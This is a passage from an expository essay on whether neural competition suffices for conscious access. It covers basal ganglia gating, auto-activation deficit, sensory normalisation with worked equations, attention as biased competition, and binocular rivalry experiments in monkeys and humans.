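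The drug's effect in the striatum is also somewhat uncertain. At low doses, cabergoline may act mainly on receptors that reduce bursts of dopamine. It lowered blood pressure, and 85% of the volunteers guessed correctly when they had taken it, but it did not change how often they blinked, which some researchers use as a rough measure of dopamine activity. Boonstra and colleagues suggest that dopamine might matter more when stimuli compete in different parts of a scene, because their targets competed only with items that came before or after them. The experiment is evidence against the idea that modest changes at D2 receptors control access in these tasks, but it does not test whether people could see normally if the striatum stopped working.

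A much larger loss of dopamine occurred by accident in six drug users in California, who took synthetic heroin contaminated with a chemical that destroyed the dopamine-producing neurons of their basal ganglia (Tononi and Koch, 2008). They could not move or speak, yet they were fully conscious. Their case makes animal experiments harder to interpret. Boonstra and colleagues mention mice without dopamine that do not attend to important stimuli or choose suitable actions, which some researchers take as a sign that dopamine is critical for the expression of consciousness. Someone who saw only the drug users' behaviour might have drawn the same conclusion about them.

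### Waking, sleep and anaesthesia

The basal ganglia may also help to determine whether an animal is conscious at all. Afrasiabi, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020, *More than just front or back*) recorded from macaques that were awake, lightly asleep or under anaesthesia. Their electrodes were in the caudate (part of the striatum), the central lateral thalamus, parietal cortex and the frontal eye field.

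The researchers estimated integrated information, a measure of how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. They found the division of the recorded areas that lost the least information and measured that loss. A computer program using this measure identified the monkey's state with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Accuracy fell most when they removed combinations of areas that included the caudate, the thalamus or the deep layers of parietal cortex. Removing the frontal recordings made less difference.

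Stimulating the thalamus also roused anaesthetised monkeys. On a 10-point scale of consciousness, the monkeys averaged 4.4 during effective stimulation and 0.7 during control stimulation. Changes in integrated information correlated with changes in the monkeys' scores (r = 0.62). As the monkeys became more conscious, activity in the thalamus and caudate became more closely tied to parietal cortex and less to frontal cortex.

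Afrasiabi and colleagues concluded that theories of consciousness have wrongly neglected the striatum. The published version is titled *Consciousness depends on integration between parietal cortex, striatum, and thalamus* (2021), but "depends" is too strong for the striatum. They stimulated the thalamus and only recorded from the caudate, whose activity might change because the monkey wakes up. The frontal eye field is also only a small part of the frontal cortex, so their results are little evidence about the rest of it.

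The monkeys rested in a dark, quiet room, so the experiment concerned their level of consciousness, not which content they had access to. A brain structure can control the level without selecting or carrying any content. Tononi points out that damage to the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, can cause coma, but the network seems to work mostly like an external on-switch for the cortex and thalamus.

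Other studies of anaesthesia and brain stimulation implicate the striatum without settling its role. Trapp and her colleagues cite a scanning study in which the anaesthetic propofol weakened connections between the putamen, another part of the striatum, and the rest of the brain, while connections between the thalamus and cortex were relatively preserved. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, a follow-up to the macaque experiments, reports that synchrony between the cortex and striatum increased abnormally as consciousness fell, so closer coupling with the striatum does not always accompany more consciousness.

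### Patients with damage on both sides

If the basal ganglia control what enters the workspace, severe damage to them on both sides of the brain should have a large effect on conscious thought. In the 1980s, Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with such damage, mainly in the pallidum. Left alone, these patients might do nothing for hours, and when asked what they had been thinking about, they said their minds were blank. Yet they could often respond normally when given a task or a question, and some did well on intelligence tests. Neurologists now call this condition auto-activation deficit.

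These patients clearly have conscious access to at least some contents. They can understand a question, reason about it and report the answer, and they can even report that their minds were empty. They seem to lack a way to start a train of thought or action without someone else's help. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the workspace could ignite either spontaneously or in response to a stimulus. The patients may have lost spontaneous ignition but kept the ignition that a stimulus triggers.

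A 2008 experiment by Liane Schmidt and colleagues suggests that the missing step lies between motivation and action. Thirteen patients with this condition squeezed a handgrip. They adjusted their force about as well as patients with Parkinson's disease when told how hard to squeeze, but not when squeezing harder could win them more money. Their skin still responded to the different amounts of money, as it does in emotional arousal, so their brains had registered its value.

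Auto-activation deficit is also hard to explain if the basal ganglia act as a simple gate. The inner segment of the pallidum blocks actions by inhibiting the thalamus, so destroying it should open the gate and let in many irrelevant thoughts. Patients instead have a blank mind, which is nearly the opposite. This may be because the damage often includes the outer segment, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus and the remaining output neurons in the substantia nigra. Without that inhibition, the surviving output could become stronger and keep the gate shut. Another possibility is that the patients have lost the motivation that usually prompts thoughts, so there are none for the gate to let through.

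The lesions are rarely complete, and a little surviving tissue might be enough for prompted thought. Even so, the patients do not lose whole categories of content, such as colours, words or faces, though we would expect them to if the basal ganglia carried that content. Their condition is better evidence that the basal ganglia help to start thoughts.

### Where theories of consciousness place the basal ganglia

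Of the main positions, Björn Merker's ties consciousness most closely to selection beneath the cortex. Merker argued in 2007 that an animal must choose a target, an action and a need to satisfy together, because each choice depends on the others. A thirsty animal should approach water, for example, but not if a predator is next to it. He proposed that the upper brainstem combines these choices, that consciousness is the form in which it combines them, and that the cortex supplies much of the detail.

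Merker's best-known evidence comes from children born with almost none of their cerebral cortex. Many are awake for much of the day, smile and laugh, and respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar people. If this behaviour is a sign of experience, then experience may not require much cortex. The behaviour is weaker evidence about conscious access, because the children cannot report or reason about what they perceive, and some have remnants of cortex that might contribute. Merker also placed the centre of the system supporting consciousness in the brainstem, which includes the colliculus that the basal ganglia inhibit. Even if he is right, the basal ganglia may influence consciousness without being where it occurs.

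Many systems share one set of muscles, a problem that Redgrave and his colleagues thought the basal ganglia solve. Ezequiel Morsella starts from the same problem. In 2005 he proposed that consciousness is needed when systems with different aims have to influence the same voluntary action. Someone carrying a very hot plate, for example, feels both the urge to drop it and the wish not to. People feel nothing when signals conflict over the size of their pupils, because voluntary muscles are not involved. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* develops a similar idea, noting that actions cut off from consciousness often look impulsive or inappropriate, as if too little information had influenced them.

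Masked primes make two hand responses compete when the person knows the reason for only one, so not every conflict over voluntary muscles is fully conscious. Morsella and Poehlman's view allows for this. If every such conflict were conscious, competition in the basal ganglia would be a poor contrast case. In a later, 2016 version of the theory, Morsella and his colleagues describe consciousness as presenting information to an unconscious process that chooses the action, and the basal ganglia could be part of that process.

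Integrated information theory, by contrast, excludes the basal ganglia because of how they are connected. Tononi's 2004 version of the theory identifies consciousness with the capacity to integrate information and measures this capacity at a system's weakest division. Suppose the two sides of a cortical network can exchange 60 bits across its weakest division, while a loop through the basal ganglia can exchange only 5 bits with the network. Including the loop moves the weakest division to the connection between the loop and the cortex, which lowers the value for the whole system to 5. The cortical network scores higher without the loop, so the theory excludes the loop, however much it affects what the cortex does. Adding more loops in parallel does not change this.

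Tononi's argument depends on the basal ganglia loops being narrow and separate. McHaffie, Stanford and colleagues (2005) support this in *Subcortical loops through the basal ganglia*, where they describe the loops as parallel and largely segregated. But Boonstra and colleagues note that inputs from different cortical regions converge in the striatum, and Afrasiabi and colleagues note that the thalamus also excites the striatum directly, so signals travel both ways.

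Selection requires the channels to interact. In the simplified circuit described earlier, the output for each action depends on the salience of all the others. The loops for movement, thought and emotion could still be separate if that competition is only among movements within the motor loop, but they cannot be fully insulated if the basal ganglia settle conflicts between widely separated systems, as Redgrave and colleagues claimed. The exchange between the loops might still be too small to bring them into the main system, but someone would have to measure it. In any case, the theory is about experience, so excluding the basal ganglia on these grounds would not show that they play no part in access.

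People become less aware of the details of a task as they master it. Tononi suggests that the brain delegates parts of a practised task to insulated circuits, including loops beneath the cortex. Trapp and colleagues, however, cite evidence that the basal ganglia become less involved as a habit forms, and suggest that connections within the cortex and with the thalamus take over. If they are right, a practised action can become less conscious while the basal ganglia do less, so moving the task to the basal ganglia cannot by itself explain the loss of awareness.

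Workspace theorists usually treat the basal ganglia as unconscious support for the cortex. Their simulations produce ignition and an attentional blink without a striatum, so a gate in the basal ganglia is not necessary in principle, although real brains may have one. Such a gate would fit the theory easily, since it could raise or lower the threshold for ignition while the cortex carried and broadcast the content.

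However, if the basal ganglia act as a gate, they are a less clear example of competition without conscious access. Competition in the loops to prefrontal cortex would then be part of the competition for the workspace, though competition between movements in the motor loop could still serve as an example. The two loops have much the same circuitry, but the motor loop leads to areas that move the body, and the prefrontal loop leads to areas that store and share information. If only the prefrontal loop affects what a person can report, the difference must come from where the output goes, because both loops select in the same way.

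## Lateral inhibition and normalisation in sensory cortex

The basal ganglia are an awkward example of competition without conscious access, because they may help to control what enters the workspace. Sensory systems offer simpler examples, such as the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus polyphemus*, in which Haldan Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff measured lateral inhibition in the 1950s. *Using the Horseshoe Crab, Limulus Polyphemus, in Vision Research* (Liu and Passaglia, 2009) explains that the animal's retinal neurons are large and easy to reach, and that researchers have learned a good deal about our own eyes by studying the crab's.

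### An eye without a brain

The crab's eye contains many light receptors, called ommatidia. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* describes a 1959 experiment in which Ratliff and Hartline recorded from one receptor while moving the boundary between a bright rectangle and a dark one across the eye. When all the other receptors were covered, this receptor fired rapidly in the light and much more slowly in the dark. When the others were uncovered, its firing also peaked just on the bright side of the boundary and dipped just on the dark side.

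Simple subtraction reproduces the effect. Suppose receptors in a row get an input of 10 on the bright side and 5 on the dark side, and each receptor's response is its own input minus a tenth of each neighbour's input. Far from the boundary, receptors respond at 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 8 on the bright side and 5 − 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 4 on the dark side. The last bright receptor has one dim neighbour, so it responds at 8.5. The first dark receptor has one bright neighbour, so it responds at 3.5. The difference at the boundary is therefore 5, compared with 4 between bright and dark receptors further away, which makes the edge stand out.

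In the real eye, the inhibition depends on how fast the neighbours fire, so the receptors inhibit each other, as in the two-unit model. Hartline and Ratliff showed this by lighting a third group of receptors, which could inhibit the second group but was too far away to affect the first. The first group then fired faster. This effect is called disinhibition, and the basal ganglia release movements by the same principle.

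Hartline and Ratliff did much of this work on eyes removed from the animal. A detached eye has nothing that could report an edge, reason about it or plan around it, so it lacks conscious access. The competition also has no single winner, because receptors on both sides of the edge keep firing.

Vertebrates have a similar arrangement. *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina* describes how a large spot of light produces a signal in the cones (the receptors for daylight vision) that opposes their direct response to light. The signal comes from horizontal cells, which extend sideways for hundreds of micrometres and feed back onto the cones.

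### Surround suppression in the cortex

Visual signals first reach the cortex in an area called V1. Each neuron there responds to a small part of the scene, its receptive field, and most respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle. If suitable stripes appear inside the receptive field, adding more stripes around them usually makes the neuron fire less, even though the surrounding stripes have little effect by themselves. This is called surround suppression. Similarly, a patch of texture looks fainter to people when a high-contrast texture surrounds it.

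In 2012, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues identified one type of cell that contributes to surround suppression in mice. Most neurons in the upper layers of V1 respond less as a pattern spreads beyond their receptive fields, but inhibitory neurons that contain the hormone somatostatin respond more, because long horizontal fibres within the cortex excite them. When the team reduced the activity of these inhibitory neurons, surround suppression weakened but did not disappear, so other cells or earlier stages of vision must also contribute.

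### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

Stripes can also suppress a V1 neuron from inside its receptive field. If a neuron prefers vertical stripes, horizontal stripes alone may leave it silent, but laying them over the vertical ones reduces its response. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1999), in *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells*, explain this effect, called cross-orientation inhibition, with a model that John Robson proposed in 1988 and David Heeger formalised in the early 1990s. In the model, each neuron's response is its own input divided by the pooled input of its neighbours, an operation called normalisation:

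response_i = D_i^n / (s^n + Σ_j D_j^n)

Here D_i is the drive to neuron i, meaning how strongly the stimulus would excite it before the division. The sum includes neuron i itself. The constant s determines how strong the drive must be before the response starts to level off, and n, which averages about 2 in V1, exaggerates differences between drives. In an example with n = 2 and s = 1, one neuron has a drive of 5 while a second neuron's drive changes.

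| Drive to neuron 2 | Response of neuron 1 | Response of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Alone, neuron 1 has a drive of 5 and responds at 25/(1 + 25) = 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. When a 
second neuron has a drive of 10, neuron 1 responds at only 25/(1 + 25 + 100) = 0.20, although its own stimulus has not changed. Neurons with equal drives share the response evenly, and as the drives become more unequal, the competition approaches winner-take-all.

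The responses cannot add up to more than 1, no matter how many neurons are active or how strong their drives are. Neighbouring neurons therefore compete for a limited total, much as contents compete for a limited-capacity workspace. A capacity limit is evidently easy to build and can exist in a small patch of tissue.

Normalisation is still a mild form of competition. Both neurons have the same denominator, so the ratio of their responses is always (D_1/D_2)^n. The neuron with the stronger drive always responds more strongly, but the other never falls completely silent, and the outcome does not depend on which neuron responded more strongly before. To get a single winner, the brain needs a later stage with a threshold. For instance, a neuron at that stage with a threshold of 0.3 would respond only to the stronger signal in the third row of the table.

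The same equation fits the responses of cells in very different animals and tissues. In fruit flies, an odour that does not excite a particular smell neuron can reduce its response to an odour that does. In turtles, background light reduces a cone's response to a flash. Some neurons in monkey parietal cortex respond to the amount of juice that an eye movement will earn, and they respond less when other eye movements would earn more. This kind of competition is unlikely to be sufficient for conscious access, because that would mean a turtle's cone has conscious access.

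The equation describes the outcome but not how neurons produce it. Carandini and colleagues proposed that neurons make each other's membranes leakier, so that the same input current has less effect, but they acknowledged that only some recordings showed the expected leak. Priebe and Ferster (2008) argue that many effects usually attributed to lateral inhibition in the cortex can arise without it. The signals entering V1 already level off at high contrast, and cortical neurons fire only above a threshold. Together, these two properties can make one pattern appear to suppress another. In line with this, drugs that block the main inhibitory receptors in V1 leave cross-orientation inhibition intact. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* develops another possibility, that cortical circuits amplify weak inputs more than strong ones.

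Stimuli may compete in V1 even where the neurons representing them do not inhibit one another. Surround suppression is more likely than cross-orientation inhibition to depend on connections within the cortex. It starts later and is strongest when the surrounding stripes match those in the centre, as expected if it came from cortical neurons that prefer a particular angle.

### Competition under anaesthesia

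Much of the evidence for normalisation comes from unconscious animals. In experiments published in 1997, Carandini and colleagues recorded from V1 in anaesthetised, paralysed macaques while showing them many striped patterns, some alone and some superimposed. The normalisation equations fitted the neurons' responses well. In 2009, Laura Busse, Alex Wade and Matteo Carandini recorded from populations of V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. When two superimposed patterns had similar contrast, the population represented both about equally, but when one had much higher contrast, the population responded almost as if the other were absent.

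Inhibition also remains tied to the stimulus under anaesthesia. *Characterization of iGABASnFR2 for in vivo mesoscale imaging of intracortical GABA dynamics* reports measurements of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, in animals under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Touching a whisker or limb, or showing a visual stimulus, increased GABA in the matching sensory area about 75 to 150 milliseconds later.

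Waking changes the strength and spread of inhibition. Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2013), in *Inhibition dominates sensory responses in the awake cortex*, measured the excitation and inhibition that single neurons in mouse visual cortex received. Under anaesthesia, the two were matched in size and varied similarly with stimulus position, and the neurons gave prolonged responses to stimuli across a large region. In awake mice, inhibition was much stronger than excitation and was evoked by stimuli across a very broad region, while the neurons' responses were briefer and more selective. Adesnik and colleagues also found that the somatostatin neurons they studied were far more active in awake mice than in anaesthetised ones.

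Normalisation occurs in both anaesthetised and awake animals. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, found it in awake mice, with a range of strengths similar to that in cats and macaques. This comparison does not isolate the effect of anaesthesia, because the species and methods also differ, but it gives no sign that competition in V1 requires wakefulness.

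An anaesthetised animal cannot use what its visual cortex detects to reason or to control its behaviour flexibly, so the detected content is not poised for use in Block's sense. Competition in V1 is therefore not sufficient for conscious access. This argument assumes that the anaesthetic worked, but a paralysed animal could be awake and unable to show it. In a 2017 study of people under general anaesthesia, Robert Sanders and colleagues kept the paralysing drug out of one forearm, and 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand when asked. However, normalisation is routinely found in anaesthetised animals, and occasional lapses into awareness are unlikely to explain all of those findings.

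Anaesthesia is much less informative about what must be added to competition to produce access. It changes arousal, long-range communication and the balance of inhibition together, so the missing ingredient could be any of them. One could also argue that access depends on the strong, fast inhibition of the waking cortex, and that competition under anaesthesia does not reproduce it well. Testing that argument requires awake people. Del Cul and colleagues' masking experiment helps somewhat, because the local competition between digit and mask did not appear to determine whether awake people saw the digit.

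### How attention tilts the contest

In an awake animal, attention can change which stimulus wins. Desimone (1998) describes attention as "biased competition", in which all the stimuli in view compete for control over behaviour and attention gives some of them an advantage. On this account, the stimuli would compete even without attention.

In 1999, Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone tested both parts of this idea in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*. Neurons in V2 and V4, visual areas beyond V1, often have receptive fields large enough to contain two small objects. In the first experiment, a monkey looked at a central dot while coloured bars, which it had no reason to attend to, appeared inside the receptive field of a V4 neuron. One bar, the reference, stayed the same throughout the session, and the researchers paired it with each of 16 others.

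One typical neuron fired 11.8 times a second for the reference bar alone and 4.5 times for a yellow bar alone. When both appeared, it fired 5.3 times a second, less than half its response to the reference bar alone. When the reference bar appeared with a different bar, which produced 17.8 spikes a second alone, the neuron fired 13.8 times a second. Across all 16 bars, the response to a pair was close to a weighted average of the responses to each bar alone, with a weight of about two thirds on the added bar. The weights differed between neurons, but 16 of the 18 showed this kind of averaging.

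In the second experiment, the monkeys had to watch one location for a diamond-shaped target. When they attended to one of the two bars in the receptive field, the neuron's response moved towards the level that bar produced alone. Attending to the less effective bar therefore made the neuron fire less, even though both bars were still there.

Reynolds and colleagues reproduced these results with a small model in which each stimulus sends both excitation and inhibition to the neuron. If E is the total excitation and I is the total inhibition, the neuron settles at

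y = E / (E + I + 0.2)

Suppose the preferred stimulus sends excitation of 0.8 and inhibition of 0.2, while the poor stimulus sends excitation of 0.1 and inhibition of 0.9. Attention multiplies both the excitation and the inhibition from the attended stimulus by 5.

| Stimuli and attention | E | I | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred stimulus alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Poor stimulus alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
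| Both, attention elsewhere | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| Both, attending to the preferred one | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Both, attending to the poor one | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

Attending to the preferred stimulus has a smaller effect when it appears alone, raising the response only from 0.67 to 0.77.

John Reynolds and David Heeger built the same idea into the normalisation equation in 2009. In their model, attention multiplies a neuron's drive before the division, so a small advantage can become a large one. If two neurons each have a drive of 5, both respond at 0.49. If attention increases one drive by half, to 7.5, that neuron's response rises to 0.68 and the other's falls to 0.30. Without the second neuron, the same increase would raise the response only from 0.96 to 0.98.

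*The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites recordings from higher visual areas of the monkey brain that specialise in one category of object. There, the response to two objects together often matched the stronger of the responses to each object alone, instead of falling between them. The normalisation equation can produce both outcomes, since it gives close to an average when the drives are similar and close to winner-take-all when they are not.

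Local competition like this can supply the workspace without being part of it. Suppose each normalised response feeds a self-exciting unit like the one described earlier, which ignites when its input stays above 0.5. With equal drives, both inputs are 0.49 and neither unit ignites. If attention raises one input to 0.68, that unit ignites and stays on, while the other remains off. The visual circuit sets the strength of each candidate and attention favours one of them, while the threshold and the lasting activity belong to a later stage.

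Trapp and colleagues point out that biased competition is a theory about single neurons and does not specify where the bias comes from. They favour the prefrontal cortex as the source. In a model by Vitay and Hamker, prefrontal signals pass through the basal ganglia and bias a competition between objects in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for object recognition. If the brain works this way, the current content of the workspace could influence which visual signals become strong enough to replace it.

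A stimulus that wins the competition with the help of attention may still not reach conscious access. Trapp and colleagues cite several experiments, including Naccache and colleagues' study of unseen numbers, in which attention changed how the brain processed stimuli that people did not consciously see. An attended signal may be too weak or too brief to trigger ignition.

### Lamme's recurrent processing theory

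Victor Lamme disagrees with workspace theorists about what happens before that later stage. In his recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and this sweep is unconscious even if it reaches the motor cortex. Higher visual areas then send signals back to lower ones, and this exchange is already an experience. If the exchange spreads to frontal and parietal areas, the person can also report the experience. On this view, Block's patient G.K. could have experienced the face he denied seeing, and the visual cortex may be the wrong place to look for competition without consciousness.

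In 1998, Victor Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse showed awake and anaesthetised macaques a textured square on a background with a different texture. In awake monkeys, V1 neurons first responded to the texture in their receptive fields, then fired more if that texture belonged to the square than if it belonged to the background. A neuron with a small receptive field can hardly detect which one the texture belongs to without input from its neighbours or from higher areas. Under anaesthesia, the early response remained but the later difference disappeared.

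This result limits what the recordings from anaesthetised animals can establish. They show that fast competition, such as cross-orientation inhibition, continues without consciousness. Lamme could accept that, because his theory ties experience to recurrent activity rather than competition. The recordings are not evidence against the claim that slower, recurrent activity is conscious, because anaesthesia seems to abolish at least some of that activity.

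The usual reply is that Lamme's claim concerns phenomenal consciousness. He too holds that conscious access requires activity to spread well beyond the visual cortex, so he and workspace theorists largely agree about why competition in V1 is not enough for access. They disagree about whether people like G.K. experience what they cannot report.

Trapp and colleagues object to Lamme's account of experience too. One of their models of attention relies heavily on feedback between visual areas, which strengthens relevant signals and helps bind an object's features together, but they see no reason to think this feedback explains consciousness. They regard recurrent activity as necessary but not sufficient. The retina poses a similar problem, because its cones and horizontal cells also form a feedback loop. If that loop produces no experience, recurrence alone cannot be enough, and Lamme has to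 explain what else the loops between visual areas have.

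## Binocular rivalry with and without awareness

If one eye sees vertical stripes and the other sees horizontal stripes in the same place, people usually see one set for a second or two, then the other, rather than a grid. This alternation, called binocular rivalry, continues for as long as they look. The losing image disappears although it is still in front of an open eye, so the competition seems to determine what the person consciously sees. If rivalry is only inhibition between groups of visual neurons, a local selection circuit may be enough for conscious access after all.

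People have little control over which image they see. Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, notes that they can learn to change how fast the images alternate, but cannot keep one image in view for as long as they like. A brighter or more familiar image tends to be visible more of the time.

### Mutual inhibition and fatigue

The standard model adds fatigue to the two-unit competition described earlier. Units A and B respond to the two images, inhibit each other and tire as they fire:

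x_A = max(0, 1 − 1.5·x_B − f_A)

x_B = max(0, 1 − 1.5·x_A − f_B)

Here x is a unit's activity and f is its fatigue. Both inputs are 1. Activity changes almost instantly, while fatigue moves towards the unit's current activity with a time constant of 2.5 seconds. The table shows one period in which A is active and B is silent.

| Seconds since A took over | Fatigue of A | Activity of A | Inhibition of B | Input to B minus its fatigue |
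|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A fatigues and inhibits B less, while B recovers. After 2.35 seconds, the inhibition is too weak to keep B from firing. B starts to fire and weakens A, which reduces A's inhibition of B further, and A quickly falls silent. B now inhibits A, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

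In this form the model is too regular, because every period lasts exactly 2.35 seconds. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis tested a monkey whose periods had nearly the same average, 2.34 seconds, but a standard deviation of 1.15 seconds. Modellers therefore add random noise, which can trigger an early switch when the values in the last two columns are close. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* describes work in which the models fitted human data best when neither fatigue nor noise dominated.

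The units in this model do not excite themselves, and *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity* also sets self-excitation to zero in its version. Two images can therefore alternate, each completely suppressing the other, without anything like ignition.

### Which neurons follow what the animal sees

Monkeys also experience rivalry, and researchers can train them to report it. Leopold and Logothetis (1996), in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, had two monkeys press levers to show which of two striped patterns they saw. To check the reports, the researchers sometimes showed both eyes the same pattern, and the monkeys responded correctly more than 95% of the time.

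Few neurons at the first stage of the cortex stopped firing when their image disappeared from view, though most should have if rivalry were a contest between the eyes at that stage. These figures from Leopold and Logothetis and from Logothetis's later review show that the share of neurons whose firing changed with the animal's reports rose steadily along the visual pathway.

| Visual area | Neurons that changed with the reports |
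|---|---|
| V1 and V2, the earliest areas | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4, which responds to form | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT, which responds to motion | 43% |
| Temporal lobe areas for objects and faces | about 90% |

The sample from V1 and V2 is small, but the gap between 18% and 90% is far too large to be chance. Not all of these neurons followed the visible image. Of the 26 in V4, twelve fired most when the monkey saw their preferred stripes and six when those stripes were suppressed. The other eight had no preference under ordinary viewing. Logothetis suggests that the neurons that fired most during suppression may belong to a separate inhibitory mechanism.

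After-effects also suggest that the early visual cortex keeps processing the losing image. After someone stares at tilted stripes, vertical ones look tilted the other way. Logothetis explains that the strength of this effect depends on how long the stripes were in front of the eye, whether or not rivalry hid them for part of that time.

Other methods show more suppression at early stages. Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, scanned three people and found that activity followed perception even in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Earlier recordings from single neurons in monkeys showed no such effect there. Scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which may partly reflect feedback from the cortex that hardly alters how often neurons fire.

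Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous flashing suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, used a stronger method, in which a flickering pattern shown to one eye can hide an image shown to the other for a long time. In two awake macaques, the flicker reduced the tuned response of V1 neurons to a striped pattern by 84% and 61%. A computer program could still use these neurons' responses to identify which of 12 orientations the stripes had, with 82% and 90% accuracy, compared with about 8% by chance. So V1 can retain a good deal of information about an image that should be invisible. But the study compared responses to stripes with and without the flicker, so some of the reduction may be ordinary normalisation unrelated to visibility.

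*A new no-report paradigm* describes recordings in which face-selective neurons in the temporal lobe carried information about the suppressed image as well as the visible one. Activity there, too, reflects more than what the animal sees.

### Rivalry between patterns that nobody sees

The recordings suggest that visual areas resolve the conflict gradually. They do not show whether the early part of this process needs awareness, because the monkeys were awake and saw one of the images throughout. In 2016, Zou, He and Zhang tested this with stripes that swapped colours at 30 cycles per second, too fast for people to see anything but a uniform patch. The invisible stripes still caused a tilt after-effect and activated early visual cortex, but produced little response in frontal and parietal areas.

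They then showed invisible stripes to one eye and faint visible stripes to the other. The invisible stripes competed more strongly with the visible ones than a truly uniform patch did, even though the stripes and the patch looked the same. When both eyes received invisible stripes at different angles, people had nothing to report, so the researchers flashed brief probes to one eye at a time. The results suggested that the two patterns were suppressing each other in a sustained rivalry. This finding is the most important for separating competition from awareness, but it is also the most indirect.

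Anaesthesia removes awareness altogether. Also in 2016, Xu and colleagues imaged V1 in anaesthetised monkeys while the two eyes received conflicting images. Neurons in V1 form columns that each favour one eye, and the left-eye and right-eye columns took turns being more active. Changing the images affected this alternation much as it affects what awake people report. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* describes a related effect, in which an image newly shown to one eye suppresses an older image in the other. The resulting change in V1 was small, and about the same size in anaesthetised and awake macaques.

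Xu and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with Leopold and Logothetis's finding that rivalry left almost all the monocular neurons they recorded unaffected. Xu and colleagues' imaging pools signals from many neurons and depends partly on blood flow, so it may have picked up changes too small to see in the firing of single cells. Even if the effect is small, V1 in the anaesthetised monkeys showed competition with alternating dominance, though the monkeys presumably saw neither image.

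### Whether rivalry needs attention

Other experiments suggest that awake people have to attend to the images for rivalry to occur. In *Binocular rivalry requires visual attention*, Zhang, Jamison and colleagues (2011) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while each eye's image flickered at its own rate, producing a brain rhythm at that rate (frequency tagging). In ordinary rivalry, one rhythm strengthens as the other weakens. When people turned their attention elsewhere, this alternation stopped, and the recordings suggested that the brain was combining the two images.

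The model with fatigue can behave this way too. When inhibition strength is 1.5, the units alternate. If it falls to 0.9, neither can silence the other, and both settle at an activity of about 0.34. Attention might provide the boost needed to move the units from this mixed state to alternation.

In the model Li, Rankin and colleagues (2017) present in *Attention model of binocular rivalry*, inhibition acts between the eyes and takes effect in about 20 milliseconds, while attention acts between the patterns, whichever eye they come from, and takes about 150 milliseconds. The pattern with the stronger response attracts more attention, which further strengthens that response and weakens the response to its rival. Without attention, the responses alternate briefly when the images appear and then settle at the same level.

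An anaesthetised monkey presumably cannot attend to anything, so Li and colleagues' model does not predict the lasting alternation that Xu and colleagues saw. One possible explanation is that a demanding task elsewhere may weaken responses to the images as well as drawing attention away from them, and an anaesthetised animal has no such task. Anaesthesia might also change the circuit so that it alternates without attention, but Haider and colleagues found that inhibition is relatively weaker under anaesthesia, which makes this less likely.

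Rivalry between invisible stripes is easier to reconcile with a need for attention, because Zou, He and Zhang's participants could attend to the patch without seeing the stripes in it. Sustained rivalry in awake people may therefore require attention to a place, but it does not require awareness of the competing patterns.

### The dispute over frontal cortex

Early brain scans showed activity in frontal and parietal cortex when people reported a switch. A workspace theorist might interpret this as the new image entering the workspace, or even as the frontal cortex causing the switch. But people who report a switch also have to notice it, decide what they saw and press a button.

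Stefan Frässle and colleagues studied binocular rivalry without having people press a button to report what they saw. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that the eyes automatically follow a moving pattern, so when the two eyes are shown opposite movements, the direction they follow reveals which one the person sees. Without reports, the extra frontal activity largely disappeared.

Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, went further and made the switches impossible to notice by showing the two eyes different images that viewers could not tell apart. Perception still switched between the eyes, but the frontal and parietal response became negligible. They concluded that this activity is a consequence of switches rather than their cause, and that the brain can select between alternatives outside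 its executive systems.

A brain scan can miss a change that recordings from neurons would detect. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, implanted 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of each of two macaques that had never been trained to report what they saw. They showed one eye a pattern drifting upwards and the other a pattern drifting downwards, and inferred from the monkeys' eye movements which direction each monkey saw.

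When the monkey saw only one pattern, 364 units (single neurons or small groups) fired more for one direction than the other. During rivalry, 277 of these fired more on average when their preferred direction was visible, and the difference was significant for 147. Only 15 fired significantly more when it was suppressed. Within single recording sessions, a computer program identified the visible direction from prefrontal activity with 86% accuracy on average, compared with 50% by chance. A program trained on ordinary viewing also worked on rivalry, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex represents a direction in the same way whether or not it competed with another.

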